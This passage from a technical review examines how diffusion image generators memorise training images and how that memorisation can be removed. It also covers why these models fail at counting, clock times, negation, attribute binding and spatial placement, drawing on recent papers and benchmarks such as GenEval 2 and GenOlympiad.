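If an image depends on weights throughout the network, a developer may have to change the whole network to remove it. Kowalczuk and colleagues retrained all the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4's image network so that embeddings that had produced a memorised image instead produced varied pictures of the same subject. They also trained on ordinary captioned images to preserve the model's other abilities.

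They did this for 112 exact-copy images, in five passes that took about two and a half hours on one chip. In the same 50-step test as before, the model reproduced only 2% of the images. FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6, but the score on a test of whether objects have the textures named in the prompt fell from 0.43 to 0.37.

The removal is less complete than the figure of 0.02 suggests. When the search started from random embeddings and lasted 100 steps, it recovered 29% of the images. Retraining against embeddings from longer searches reduced this to 5%, so the result depends on how long the developers search during retraining.

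More limited changes did worse. Two methods for erasing whole concepts left 97% and 98% of the images recoverable, and SISS, a method for removing individual training images, left 39%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a simple correction to each layer, still left some images recoverable after 50 passes.

Kowalczuk and colleagues interpret the failure of LoRA as further evidence that memorisation is spread through the model. But their corrections covered all the fully connected layers, and in one version the convolutions as well, so the experiment limited how complex the changes could be rather than where they were made. Testing whether changing one part of the network would be enough would require fully retraining each part while freezing the rest.

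An image could also have a definite location that a search through individual neurons or weights would miss. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, studied LoRAs that people had trained on a few images to teach a model a new style or character, and that reproduced some of those images. They wrote the correction to each layer as a sum of simple components:

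ΔW = Σ s_i · u_i · v_iᵀ

Each component responds to one direction of the input, v_i, and produces output along another direction, u_i, with strength s_i. Each direction usually combines many neurons. The team measured how closely the components align with the main directions of the original model's weights.

In LoRAs trained on data that included 50 images repeated 50 times each, keeping only the well-aligned components reduced copying to the level of the original model. Keeping only the poorly aligned ones left copying high and made the pictures worse. This is good evidence that what a LoRA memorises can be largely separated from the rest of what it learns. The separation is incomplete, however, since the method only reduced SSCD similarity from 0.76 to 0.54 for a LoRA trained on Pokémon pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5. It also needs the original model for comparison, and no such reference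 exists for images that Stable Diffusion memorised in its original training.

### Concentrated and balanced activity

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, asked what memorisation should look like inside a network simple enough to analyse. Their denoiser has one layer of hidden units:

f(x) = W_2 · max(0, W_1ᵀx)

Each column of W_1 is the pattern for one hidden unit. The unit is active to the extent that the noisy image x matches its pattern, and inactive if the match is negative. W_2 turns these activities back into an image.

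Suppose the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and every pair of images is negatively correlated. Zhang and colleagues prove that the training loss then has a local minimum at

W_1 = W_2 = (r_1·x_1, …, r_n·x_n, 0, …, 0)

The network stores each training image x_i, scaled by a constant r_i, in a separate column. A noisy version of a training image therefore activates almost only the unit that stores that image.

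For example, suppose a network is trained on two images of two pixels each, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), at a noise level of 0.3. With no penalty on large weights, the constants are both about 0.96. If the input is (0.9, 0.3), the first unit has an activity of 0.86 and the second has none. The output is (0.83, 0), which preserves only the input's resemblance to the first training image. Zhang and colleagues call this concentrated activity "spiky".

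The solution changes when images far outnumber hidden units and form well-separated clusters with many different members. The columns then hold the main patterns of variation within each cluster, and the network acts approximately like a separate Wiener filter for each cluster. A noisy image activates many units moderately, so its representation is balanced. As the theory predicts, when small networks were trained on five faces, the columns looked like those faces, and when they were trained on 10,000, the columns held more general patterns.

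A single network can do both. If the data contain m repeated images as well as well-sampled clusters, the loss has a local minimum at

W_1 = W_2 = (r_1·x_1, …, r_m·x_m, W_{m+1}, …, W_K)

Here each of the first m columns holds one repeated image, and each remaining block holds the patterns of one cluster. Zhang and colleagues call this the hybrid regime. A photograph repeated 100 times adds no variation, so the network has only one pattern to learn from the copies. In this regime, which describes Stable Diffusion well, the model memorises where distinct images are sparse and generalises where they are dense.

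The proofs depend on strong assumptions, including that the training images are not positively correlated, although real photographs often are. When Zhang and colleagues relaxed this condition in an experiment, the columns no longer held one image each but approximated a set of perpendicular patterns from which the network could build the training images. So even in this small network, a memorised image has its own unit only if it differs enough from the others.

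The team also measured activity in pretrained models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a diffusion transformer, and found that it was more concentrated for memorised images than for new ones. When they steered generation by adding a vector for a new style, ordinary pictures changed gradually as the vector's strength increased, whereas memorised pictures changed little at first and then abruptly. These results show that the signature exists in large models, but they do not show that the most active units contain the image.

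### Do the two results conflict?

In the two-layer network, deleting one unit can delete one image, but in Stable Diffusion an image is still recoverable after the weights that seem responsible are deleted. These results are compatible because activity can be concentrated in a few units that differ from one embedding to another. For example, four units might have activities of (8, 0, 0, 0) for one embedding and (0, 0, 8, 0) for another. Each pattern is as concentrated as possible, yet they have no active unit in common. Zhang and colleagues measured how uneven the activity is within each pattern, while Kowalczuk and colleagues measured how much the patterns differ.

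The teams also looked at different stages of the process. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared activations at the first step, when the picture is pure noise and the text has its greatest effect. Zhang and colleagues added a little noise to finished images, ran the denoiser with an empty prompt, and measured activity in the second half of the U-Net, where it expands the grid again. Different embeddings could therefore produce different activity at the start and the same concentrated pattern later.

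Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest this reconciliation themselves. They propose that pruning blocks one path to the concentrated state, but other embeddings reach it by other paths. This would explain why copies return so easily after pruning with NeMo, and it fits the signs of convergence in the deeper layers. It would also fit Kim and No's finding that changing the padding can stop a copy, since this also changes only the input.

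However, if all the paths lead to the same few units, the image may be stored in a small part of the network that NeMo and Wanda did not prune. The pruning experiments are strong evidence that Stable Diffusion does not store its copies in the weights found so far, but much weaker evidence that it does not store them in any small part of the network.

A direct test would start with many embeddings that produce the same photograph and record activity throughout the network, especially in the later layers and at low noise. If different units were active each time, the conclusion that memorisation is distributed would be much stronger. If the same units were active, researchers could switch them off and search again for embeddings that produce the photograph, with the same limit on effort and the same control images. If the search failed but the model could still produce similar pictures, those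 units would be either where the model stores the photograph or a bottleneck that every path passes through. If the model could still produce the photograph through other units, the concentrated activity would be a sign of copying but would not show where the photograph is stored. The experiment should also test directions that combine many units, because the results with LoRAs suggest that memorised content may be separable in that form even when no individual neuron holds it.

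## Which prompts do image generators still get wrong?

Image generators rarely copy a training photograph, but their new pictures often don't match the prompt. They may draw four apples instead of three or put the teapot on the wrong side. To measure these compositional errors, researchers write prompts with requirements that anyone can check by eye, generate an image for each, and count how many requirements the images meet.

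### Checking a picture element by element

GenEval, a set of 553 short prompts from 2023, became the standard test. Each prompt specifies one or two kinds of object, sometimes with colours or positions, or two to four objects of one kind. A program uses a detector trained on photographs to find the objects in each image, then applies fixed rules to decide whether the image matches the prompt.

GenEval's scoring program has become less accurate as image generators have changed. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight models. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, the program's scores were within about three points of the human ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a much newer model, the program gave 75.4% and people gave 93.1%. One of the program's rules limits how far two objects may overlap, so it is likely to reject a correct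 picture of a suitcase under a table. Given longer, rewritten prompts, the four most recent models all scored at least 94.8% with human judges, so GenEval is now of little use for comparing them.

The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts, each with three to ten elements (objects, attributes, counts or relations). The prompt "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten elements. Annotators checked each element separately, and a prompt counted as correct only if every element was correct.

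| Model (original prompts) | Elements correct | Whole prompts correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7% | 2.5% |
| SDXL | 45.3% | 4.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8% | 14.3% |
| Flux.1 dev | 67.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 31.0% |

The best result came from Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, which got 85.3% of elements and 35.8% of whole prompts right.

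Most of the difference between the two columns arises because errors compound across elements. If a model draws each element correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all k elements right with probability p^k. With 95% success per element, it gets a ten-element prompt entirely right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). At Qwen-Image's 85.3%, it would do so about 20% of the time.

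Some parts of a prompt are much harder to draw correctly than others. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. At that rate, a prompt with two relations has at most a 36% chance of producing a correct picture, if the two succeed independently. Recent models also had trouble with counts and with verbs such as "chasing", and in many of their colour errors they gave one object's colour to another.

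### Harder prompts, and help from a language model

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested newer systems on 801 prompts chosen to be as hard as possible. One prompt requires 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, and another requires a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. An AI judge marks the relevant objects in each image with boxes and lines, and a program uses the marks to check the requirements. On 117 questions of this kind, the judge's answers matched people's 91.5% of the time with the marks and 68.4% without them.

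Under strict scoring, which requires an image to meet every hard requirement, Google's Nano Banana Pro ranked first among the image generators with 23.9 out of 100. Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 15.1, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9, and no open model scored above 3.5. These scores measure the systems' limits rather than how often ordinary prompts fail.

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrite the prompts before giving them to GPT-Image-2.5. In a separate test, they had language models draw the pictures by writing code for a web page.

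| Kind of prompt (strict score) | GPT-Image-2.5 | With rewritten prompts | GPT-6 Astra, writing code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden calculation, such as the dice | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Text in the image | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| All nine kinds | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

Rewriting helped most where the language model could do the reasoning in advance. It can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131 and list them in the prompt, so that the image generator only has to draw them. Perspective is much harder to put into words. Hu and colleagues describe the gain in spatial and 3D reasoning as very limited, but their strict score actually fell, and the relaxed score, which gives partial credit, was almost unchanged at 34.3 compared with 34.6. (They left out images that the judge could not mark reliably,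 so the two scores may cover slightly different prompts.)

A longer prompt is not enough by itself: rewriting prompts with PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built for the task, left the overall score at 15.1. This agrees with *Easier Painting than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 38 models and found them weak at crowded scenes and weaker still at working out what a prompt implies. Many commercial systems rewrite prompts automatically, so the quality of a picture may depend as much on the language model as on the image network.

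### Thirteen eggs

In November 2026, a request for a picture of 13 eggs became a popular test of AI systems in China. When reporters for Upstream News (上游新闻, 2026, *生成13个鸡蛋难倒一众AI？*) tried it on Doubao, a chatbot that can generate images, it drew 12 eggs in neat rows. When they requested 14, it replied that it would add one egg to the previous picture, and drew 13. Two other chatbots, Yuanbao and Qwen, also made errors. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报, 2026, *AI集体翻车！“13个鸡蛋”为啥就那么难画？*) reported that one user tried nine image models and four drew 13 eggs at the first attempt.

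In China National Radio's report (李, 2026), *“AI画不对13个鸡蛋”冲上热搜*, Wang Jinqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences explained the failure to draw 13 eggs by pointing out that 13 is prime, so the eggs can't form a neat rectangle. He said that image generators usually get the number right on the first attempt 30 to 50% of the time when asked for more than ten objects of one kind. Li Bohan, a computer scientist in Nanjing, said that eggs usually come in boxes of standard sizes such as 12, 16 or 30, so training photographs rarely show 13. He also said that diffusion models have no built-in counter and don't draw objects one at a time.

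These explanations are plausible, but neither expert reported an experiment to test them. Egg boxes can't be the whole explanation, since Doubao also failed to draw 14 roses or 14 basketballs. When asked for 14 eggs, it drew exactly 13. If it did so by adding one egg to a picture of 12, the image network may have followed its instruction, and the mistake was that the chatbot treated the first picture as correct.

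The reports recommend specifying a layout, such as rows of five, four and four, or having another program count the eggs and correct the picture. The second remedy needs a program that can count, but Upstream News cites a test in which an open Qwen vision model gave the correct count for only 10.0% of images containing 10 to 20 objects. Adding lines that divided each image into four regions raised this to 50.4%.

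More systematic tests confirm that counting is a general weakness. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025), people counted the objects in images generated from prompts asking for each number from 1 to 15, and all the leading models of the time struggled. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey for the AAAI 2026 conference, reports that the error grows as n^β for n objects, with β between 1.2 and 1.5. Doubling the number of objects then multiplies the error by 2.3 to 2.8, although if the error is a failure rate, this can hold only over a limited range, because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

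GPT-Image-2.5's score for quantity and precision rose from 13.2 to 24.3 with rewritten prompts, which weakens the claim that better prompts can't help. The category covers angles, ratios and instrument readings as well as counting, so some of the gain may have come from those other tasks.

### How diffusion models represent number

Errors in commercial systems are weaker evidence of why diffusion models fail than errors in open models. Several companies have not said whether their systems are pure diffusion models or whether a language model produces part of the image. Researchers can also examine the internal workings of open models.

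Interpretability studies of open models suggest that the idea that image generators lack an internal counter is only partly right. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces how features inside a network influence one another, found a feature in the image-processing part of a model that becomes more active as the number of objects grows, so the model has some internal representation of quantity. For prompts about one, three and five red apples, the traced influences on this feature were nearly the same within the image-processing part but differed in the text-processing part.

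The researchers then tested these text features by steering. Using prompts for five objects, they amplified the features for one numeral and counted the objects in up to 80 images per numeral, without knowing which numeral they had amplified. Amplifying "four" gave about five and a half objects on average, and amplifying "five" gave more than six. A larger numeral always produced more objects than a smaller one, but the average never matched the numeral. This suggests that the model represents relative quantity but not exact number. However, the amplification was strong, so some of the excess may come from the intervention rather than from how the model normally represents numbers.

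*CountSteer* (Boo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that internal signals in Stable Diffusion 1.5 differ consistently between images with the right and the wrong number of objects. Steering the model's cross-attention improved its counting accuracy by about 4%. The model therefore contains some information about whether its count is right, but this intervention made only limited use of it.

The starting noise may be another cause. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) concludes that the noise determines a picture's layout more than the number in the prompt does. If the noise favours a layout with room for 12 objects, the word "thirteen" would have to change that layout, which is harder than filling the existing places. This fits the patch theory, in which each part of a picture can look right regardless of how many parts there are.

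None of these findings explains why a particular system draws 12 eggs instead of 13. The steering experiment in *DifFRACT* used prompts for five objects, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 is much older than the systems in the egg tests. If a model represents quantity only roughly, 12 and 13 would be especially hard to tell apart, because the difference is small relative to the total. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with larger numbers.

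### Clocks that return to 10:10

A clock is easier to score than a large group of eggs because the angles of its two hands show whether the model followed the prompt. Advertisers usually set watches to 10:10, and image generators tend to draw clocks showing the same time. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) measured this tendency in 52 models. Each prompt asked for three identical clocks and, except in a control condition, specified the times 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Two AI models read the clocks in 1,799 images without being given the requested times. Their readings matched for 96.0% of the clocks in the main study, and a third model or Cazzaniga settled the rest.

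All 52 models generated images from a prompt that gave no time, and in 67% of these images all three clocks showed 10:10. The 20 most recent models also received three other versions of the prompt. One gave the times in digits. Another described the positions of the hands in words. For 2:35, this description puts the hour hand seven twelfths of the way from 2 to 3 and the minute hand at 7. The third added a simple drawing of the three dials to the description.

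| Version of the prompt | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No time | – | 69% |
| Time in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Description and drawing | 75% | 2% |

(Two of the 20 models could not accept a drawing, so the last row covers 18.)

Describing the hands in words worked no better than giving the time in digits. For the 18 models that could use the drawing, adding it raised the share of correct images by 37 percentage points over digits (95% confidence interval 28 to 45). Cazzaniga repeated the test with 12 of the models on a second platform, where 54% of the images were correct with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing.

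Results varied widely between models. Two versions of GPT 2.5 drew every clock correctly from the digits alone. Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10 in all three versions of the prompt that had no drawing, but got all nine images right when the prompt included one. So MAI Image 2.5 can draw a clock at 2:35, but the written prompt alone doesn't make it do so. In an earlier trial, some images had the requested time printed in a small window on the dial while the hands stayed at 10:10. The model had evidently reproduced the time as text without using it to position the hands.

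The drawing also made some dials look flatter and simpler, which could have made them easier to draw or read, so the angles may not explain the whole gain. Cazzaniga did not test where the bias comes from. Advertising photographs seem the most likely source, but testing that would require comparing models with known training data. The commercial platforms also don't disclose exact model versions or any changes they make to prompts.

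*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) gives better evidence about diffusion because it includes open models that are known to use it. Although the prompts specified various times, 33.7% of 1,000 clocks from Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed 10:10, as did 26.2% of those from Flux.1 and 48.0% of those from its successor, Flux.2.

### Leaving things out

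Prompts such as "a bowl of fruit without bananas" cause a different problem, because they name the object that should be absent. Vatsa and colleagues describe three common errors. The model may draw the bananas anyway, apply "without" to the wrong part of the prompt, or leave out too much.

They attribute these errors partly to the training captions, which seldom mention what a picture lacks because caption writers have little reason to. About 0.6% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large web collection, contain an explicit negation, compared with 1.63% in another collection, CC3M.

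Many image generators accept a separate "negative prompt" that lists unwanted objects, such as bananas. During guidance, it replaces the empty prompt, so the sampler pushes the picture away from bananas rather than away from what the model would generate with no prompt. This avoids the need to interpret "without", but bananas may still appear.

Much less is known about how often current systems fail at negation. GenEval and GenEval 2 don't test it, and absence is hard to score, since a banana that seems to be missing may be hidden behind an apple.

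### Will larger models solve the problem?

Vatsa and colleagues argue that "simple scaling" can't close the gap between performance on single requirements and performance on combined ones. They say larger models do slightly better on single requirements but fail in the same way as smaller ones when a prompt combines several. The evidence they cite is two papers, from 2023 and 2024, on DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.

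They also argue that requirements interfere with one another. They measure this by dividing the actual success rate on combined prompts by the rate expected if the requirements were independent. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers, a model that meets each of three requirements 70% of the time should meet all three in 34% of images, but does so in only 20%, a ratio of 0.58.

A rough check using GenEval 2 scores suggests that, on average, the elements of a prompt don't interfere strongly with one another. If Qwen-Image got each element right 85.3% of the time independently, it would satisfy about 38% of the prompts, averaged over lengths from three to ten elements. Its actual score was 35.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with rewritten prompts, the predicted score is 36% and the actual score was 32.3%. Interference may be stronger in the longest prompts, where Kamath and colleagues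 found that recent models' average success was close to zero. But long prompts also contain more counts and relations, the elements that models get wrong most often.

Newer models are better at prompts that combine several requirements. Stable Diffusion 2.1 satisfied 2.5% of prompts in full, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image satisfied 31.0%. On GenOlympiad, four successive versions of GPT-Image scored 5.2, 6.0, 10.2 and 14.9. These gains are evidence that progress hasn't stalled, but they don't refute the claim about scaling, because developers also changed the training data, the text encoders and the later training stages.

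Comparisons between different sizes of the same model are more relevant. On GenOlympiad, three versions of the open model Sana, with 0.6, 1.6 and 4.8 billion parameters, scored 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0. Two versions of FLUX.2 klein, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, both scored 2.9. Size made no visible difference, as the survey would predict, but these scores are so close to zero that the test could easily miss an improvement. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* also disputes that scaling is enough to fix counting.

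Image generators may struggle with discrete logic because they process all parts of the picture in parallel and have no step at which they list the objects. Vatsa and colleagues also make this argument for counting. A language model can make such a list because it writes one item after another. This is a better argument than the survey's more ambitious claim that the continuous attention in these models is fundamentally unsuited to discrete logic. Language models use attention too, yet GPT-Image-2.5's score more than doubled when one of them rewrote the prompts.

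## Why do models misplace objects and mix up their attributes?

Image generators usually draw the objects a prompt names, but they are less reliable about which object gets which colour and where each object goes. Given the prompt "a red apple to the left of a blue teapot", the text encoder has to produce embeddings that record which object is red and which is on the left, and the image network has to apply that information in the right part of the picture. Some researchers think the text encoder loses the structure of the sentence, while others think the image network's cross-attention fails to apply what the embeddings contain.

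### The case against the text encoder

Researchers first suspected CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion. CLIP learned by matching whole captions to pictures. The wrong captions usually mentioned different things from the right one, so CLIP could find the match by recognising which objects and colours were present, without recording how they were related. Researchers call this treating a sentence as a bag of words.

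*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on computer-rendered pictures of two coloured shapes. For a picture of a green cone and a purple cylinder, CLIP had to choose among five labels: a correct one ("green cone"), two with the colours or shapes swapped ("purple cone" and "green cylinder") and two others. A model that recognises only which colours and shapes are present can't tell the correct label from the swapped ones, so it should score about 33% by guessing among those three. CLIP scored 22% on one set of pictures and 34% on another. On the first set, it chose a swapped label 73% of the time.

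However, this test requires CLIP to compare text with pictures. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) uses simple classifiers to predict an object's attribute from CLIP's text embedding or image embedding alone. Their accuracy was 96%, compared with 85% for text embeddings and 66% for image embeddings that acted as a bag of words. So both kinds of embedding contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, and CLIP fails because the two aren't aligned. This makes the matching failures weaker evidence about image generation than they seem, because Stable Diffusion never compares text embeddings with image embeddings, and its image network learns its own way of using the text.

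Position may be harder to recover than colour. When Pearson and colleagues plotted CLIP's text embeddings in two dimensions, phrases about the same two shapes formed tight groups. "Cube left sphere" sat next to "sphere left cube" and "cube right sphere", and further training mostly failed to separate them. But such a plot shows only that swapping left for right changes the embedding much less than swapping a cube for a cone, and a network could still learn to use that small difference.

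### The case against cross-attention

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) mapped how strongly each part of a Stable Diffusion picture attended to each word in the prompt. They found that attention to adjectives spread too widely across the picture, so a word like "blue" could affect more than the object it described. They also found that Stable Diffusion drew worse pictures when a prompt named two things of a similar kind.

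Attend-and-Excite (Chefer et al., 2023) strengthens cross-attention to the words for the main objects during sampling, so that the model doesn't neglect any of them. It also improves attribute binding. The method doesn't change the text encoder, which suggests that the embeddings already contained information about the neglected objects. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured how relevant each attention head was to a given visual concept, and reduced neglect by adjusting the heads accordingly.

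Attention maps can be misleading. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023) reports that changing a word in the prompt sometimes had almost no effect on the picture, even though the word's attention map highlighted the right object.

A remedy can also work by compensating for a fault elsewhere. In *CCG Diffusion* (2026), guiding attention tended to help more on Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP as its text encoder, while adding placement instructions to the prompt tended to help more on Sana, which uses the language model Gemma. For colours, the instructions helped Stable Diffusion only about a third as much as Sana. The proposed explanation is that Gemma can represent such instructions and CLIP can't. If so, guiding attention is most useful where the text encoder is weakest, and the success of Attend-and-Excite doesn't show that cross-attention caused the errors.

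### Learning to place two shapes

Wang and colleagues tested both explanations by training their small models with different text encoders. Their training set had 10,000 pictures, each with two different shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background. The captions followed a fixed pattern, such as "red triangle is above blue circle", with several phrasings for each relation. Each colour word was missing from half the captions.

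Some of the models encoded the prompt with T5 or CLIP. Others used a random vector for each word, plus a code for the word's position in the prompt. A random vector contains no information about the other words, so the image network has to combine the words by itself.

With both T5 and random vectors, the models learned the skills in the same order. They first drew the right colours, then the right shapes, then gave each shape its own colour, and finally learned to arrange the shapes correctly. The T5 models learned faster, with shorter gaps between the stages.

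One version used random vectors without the position code, so its image network received the words without their order. It drew the right shapes in 86% of pictures and the right colours in 90%, but paired them correctly in only 42% and arranged them correctly in only 21%. The last two figures are close to chance. Without word order, the model can only match colours to shapes at random, which halves the score, and then pick which shape goes on top at random, which halves it again.

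Restoring the position code raised correct pairings to 86% and correct arrangements to 84%, slightly above the T5 model's 82% and 81%. An image network can therefore work out which colour and position belong to which object without help from a language model, at least when the training captions are this simple and accurate.

### One head marks the place and another draws the object

In the model with random vectors, two attention heads mainly control how objects are arranged. Removing the first, the relation head, cut correct arrangements from 67% to 33%, in a separate test from the one that gave 84%. This head computes its query mainly from a patch's position in the picture and its key from the relation word. For "above", the product of query and key, q · k, is highest at the top of the picture and falls steadily towards the bottom. For "below and to the right", the map of q · k across the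 picture is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right".

From the first denoising step, the relation head tags the patches with the highest weights as the place for the object named first in the prompt.

The object head, two layers later, becomes active between the fourth and eighth of the 14 steps. It makes the patches of each object attend to the word for that object's shape, wherever the object is and whether the prompt names it first or second. When Wang and colleagues removed this head's attention to the shape words, the share of correct shapes fell from 90% to 76%. Removing other heads' attention to these words had little effect.

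To check whether the object head uses the tag, Wang and colleagues gave it only the position codes and the relation head's output. The tagged patches attended to "square", as they do in the full model. Without the tag, their attention showed no clear pattern. This is stronger evidence that the object head depends on the relation head than the two ablations, which show only that both heads matter. Relation heads also appeared in two smaller versions of the model. The smallest version had none and arranged only 9% of its pictures correctly.

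### Reading the position from the second object's word

The T5 model had no clear relation head of this kind. As the masking tests showed, it takes the position mainly from the word for the second shape. Wang and colleagues could describe that word's embedding approximately as a sum:

V = V_shape2 + V_colour2 + V_shape1 + V_relation

They estimated each vector from prompts that share the property in question. In "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", the embedding of "square" is roughly the sum of vectors for a square, for red, for a circle as the other shape, and for "lower left". Together, the four parts explain 73% of the variation in the embeddings. The relation accounts for 12%, but this rises to 21% after the image network first processes the text, while the share for the second shape falls from 37.5% to 15%. The network had evidently learned to amplify information about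 position.

A head in the image network then turns the relation part of the embedding into the same kind of gradient across the picture as in the other model, which explains why swapping one relation vector for another moves the shapes. Wang and colleagues added the new vector at three times its normal strength, so the experiment shows that the network uses this part of the embedding, but not how sensitive the network is to differences of normal size.

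### Why a small word can move the shapes

T5's embedding of each word depends on the surrounding words, so inserting "the" before the second object changes that object's embedding. Wang and colleagues found that the average change overlapped with the vectors for position, including the one for "lower left". The image network therefore responds to "the" partly as if it specified a position.

The overlap affects where the model places the shapes. The prompts covered all eight relations, so the average horizontal offset between the two shapes should be about zero. With "the" in the prompt, the first shape was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second, in pictures 128 pixels wide. With random vectors, an extra "the" changes only the position codes of the words after it.

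| Text encoder | "A is above B" | "A is above the B" | "A above B" | "A above the B" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random vectors | 84% | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| T5 | 81% | 50% | 61% | 40% |
| CLIP | 76% | 78% | 76% | 77% |

(The table shows the share of pictures with the correct arrangement, averaged over all eight relations.)

The results for CLIP suggest that Wang and colleagues generalise too far when they conclude that a network is fragile if it takes both an object and its position from a single word. A smaller CLIP model also took the position mainly from the second shape's word, and removing two heads that used this information made its arrangements almost random. Yet neither CLIP model lost accuracy when the prompt included "the". So a model that takes the position from one word is fragile only if the encoder also shifts that word's embedding in a direction that the image network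 uses for position. The experiments don't explain why T5 does this and CLIP doesn't.

The result also depends on the training captions. None of them had "the" before an object, so the network could not learn that the word is irrelevant. A model trained on ordinary captions would have seen "the" millions of times. The experiment shows that a model can learn a rule that works only for the phrasing it was trained on, but it doesn't suggest that adding "the" would change where a commercial system places objects.

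The one test on a full-size model gives limited support for the T5 mechanism. Wang and colleagues tested PixArt-Sigma, which also uses T5. Because it was poor at arranging objects, they chose the prompt it handled best, "A dog is on the left of a human", and masked each word in turn. Most of the information about position was in the relation word, with some in the nouns. In the small T5 model, the relation word was nearly redundant. Wang and colleagues regard the two results as consistent because the nouns contributed in both, but the main source of position information differed.

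### How Stable Diffusion loses a colour

In *TIE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar mixing in the CLIP encoders of full-size Stable Diffusion models. With prompts such as "a brown boat and a blue cat", the second object's attribute was missing or wrong much more often than the first object's.

They then masked the adjective in one layer of the text encoder at a time, so that the other words couldn't take in information from it. The share of pictures that lost the concept rose by 58.5 percentage points when they masked the adjective in the first layer, but by only 1.0 point when they masked it in a middle layer. The size of the disturbance can't explain the difference, because masking words such as "a" and "and" in the first layer changed the embeddings 8.4 times as much but raised that share by only 1.5 points.

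The image network still received the adjective's own embedding. That was evidently not enough, so much of the information about colour must reach the picture through other embeddings that absorb it in the first layer. The noun's embedding is an obvious candidate, but the mask also cut the adjective off from the end marker and the padding, and Kim and No found that the padding has a large influence on what Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws. The experiment doesn't separate these routes. It also measured whether concepts were lost, not whether colours went to the wrong object, and the two failures could have different causes.

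In another experiment, Hong and colleagues changed CLIP's finished embeddings without changing the image network. CLIP's embeddings all point partly in one common direction. Turning the embeddings of the objects and attributes further towards that direction raised the share of lost concepts from 27.3% to 35.7%. Turning them away from it reduced the share to 22.3%, and turning them by the same amount in random directions made almost no difference. The direction of the embeddings therefore causes some of the losses, but most remained after the correction.

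*Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) also attributes the problem to the final embedding. For prompts such as "Earth is a purple planet", its method uses information from the encoder's earlier layers to recover the missing attribute. An earlier layer always contains at least as much information as the layers computed from it, so this explanation depends on how much information the final embedding has lost. The image network may also fail to apply "purple" here because nearly every picture of the Earth is blue.

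Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, removed the words of a prompt one at a time. They kept the starting noise the same, so any change in the picture came from the missing word, and they scored each cross-attention head by how much its use of the words changed. They found that different heads specialise and that their roles vary over the denoising steps. This method can show which heads respond to a word, but it can't settle the dispute, because removing a word also changes the encoder's embeddings of the words after it.

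A method in *Follow the Flow* (2025) avoids this problem by encoding the full prompt before replacing some of the embeddings with padding. If the image network receives only the embedding of "apple" from "a red apple" and still generates a red apple, the encoder must have stored the colour in the noun's embedding.

Pearson and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion on their coloured shapes by using it as a classifier. Such a classifier usually works by adding noise to a picture and finding the label with which the denoiser removes the noise most accurately. The table shows the share of correct choices for combinations of shape and colour, or of shape and position, that were not in the training examples. With five options, random guessing would give 20%.

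| Model | Colours, before further training | Colours, after | Left and right, before | Left and right, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 34% | 23% | 25% | 35% |
| Stable Diffusion | 39% | 73% | 25% | 38% |

A small amount of further training taught Stable Diffusion, but not CLIP, to pair colours with new shapes. This suggests that CLIP's poor matching of text and pictures doesn't strictly limit what a diffusion model can learn. Stable Diffusion's 73% score on new combinations probably overstates the improvement, though. It scored only 52% on combinations it had been trained on, and Pearson and colleagues suspect that the new ones contained fewer of the colours it tends to confuse.

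Both models still had difficulty telling left from right. Neither scored much above the roughly 33% that a model would get by recognising only the two shapes. When Pearson and colleagues generated pictures with the further-trained Stable Diffusion, it drew the cylinder to the left of the cone even when the prompt placed it on the right. The encoder may therefore be a more serious obstacle for position than for colour, although the models were trained on only 20 to 40 pictures of each kind.

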